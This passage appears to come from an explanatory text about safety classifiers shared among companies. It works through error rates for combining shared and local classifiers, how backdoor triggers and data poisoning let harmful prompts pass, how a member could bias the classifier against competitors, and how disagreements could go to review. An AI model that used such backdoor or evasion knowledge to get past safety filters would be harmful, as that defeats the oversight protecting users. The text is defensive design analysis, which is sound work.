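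Extra safety training takes less computation than retraining, but may leave a narrow backdoor in place. A company's influence is easier to remove when separately trained classifiers vote. If five pairs of companies each train their own classifier, expelling one company means retraining only one of the five. All of this requires the coordinator to keep old model versions and the remaining members to keep the data they used.

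### A local classifier beside the shared one

A company can also keep a classifier trained only on its own data, and block a prompt if either classifier objects. Suppose the shared classifier misses 10% of harmful prompts and the local one misses 20%, while each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless prompts. If their errors are independent, the combination misses

0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of harmful prompts

and wrongly blocks

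1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99% of harmless ones.

Independence means that one classifier is equally likely to miss a harmful prompt whether or not the other missed it. The same must hold for wrongly blocking harmless prompts. The table applies these rates to a million prompts, 1,000 of them harmful. The last column assumes that all 1,000 contain a trigger that makes the shared classifier pass them.

| Block when | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts blocked | Harmful prompts missed, with a trigger |
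|---|---|---|---|
| The shared classifier objects | 100 | 9,990 | 1,000 |
| The local classifier objects | 200 | 9,990 | 200 |
| Either objects | 20 | 19,880 | 200 |
| Both object | 280 | 100 | 1,000 |

Blocking a prompt when either classifier flags it stops 80 more harmful prompts than the shared classifier alone, but it also wrongly blocks 9,890 more harmless ones, or about 124 for each extra harmful prompt stopped. A company could raise both blocking thresholds to lower this ratio, but each classifier would then miss more harmful prompts.

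The errors of real classifiers probably aren't independent. A disguised request is hard for both to catch, especially if they started from the same language model. If the local classifier misses half of the harmful prompts that the shared one misses, the combination misses 5%, rather than the 2% expected if errors were independent. In the worst case, it misses the same 10% as the shared classifier alone. Overlapping errors reduce wrongful blocking, however, which could be as low as 1% if both classifiers made the same mistakes.

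The local classifier protects against a backdoor only if the company trains it without the pool's updates. Even then, its 20% miss rate is an average, and it may miss 90% of prompts that use a trick the company has never seen. If an attacker plants a backdoor for that trick, the combination also misses 90% of those prompts. The local classifier therefore protects least against the kinds of abuse the company needed the pool to catch.

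Blocking content when either classifier flags it also gives no protection against an attacker who trains the shared classifier to block a competitor's customers. Requiring both to flag it would prevent most of that, but would let a backdoor work. A company could choose a different rule for each subject, blocking questions about weapons if either classifier flags them and suspected advertising only if both do.

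It could also send disagreements to a larger model or a person for a slower, more careful check. With the rates above and no attack, the classifiers would disagree on about 20,000 of the million prompts, and only 260 of those would be harmful. A larger model could check all 20,000, but people could probably read only a sample.
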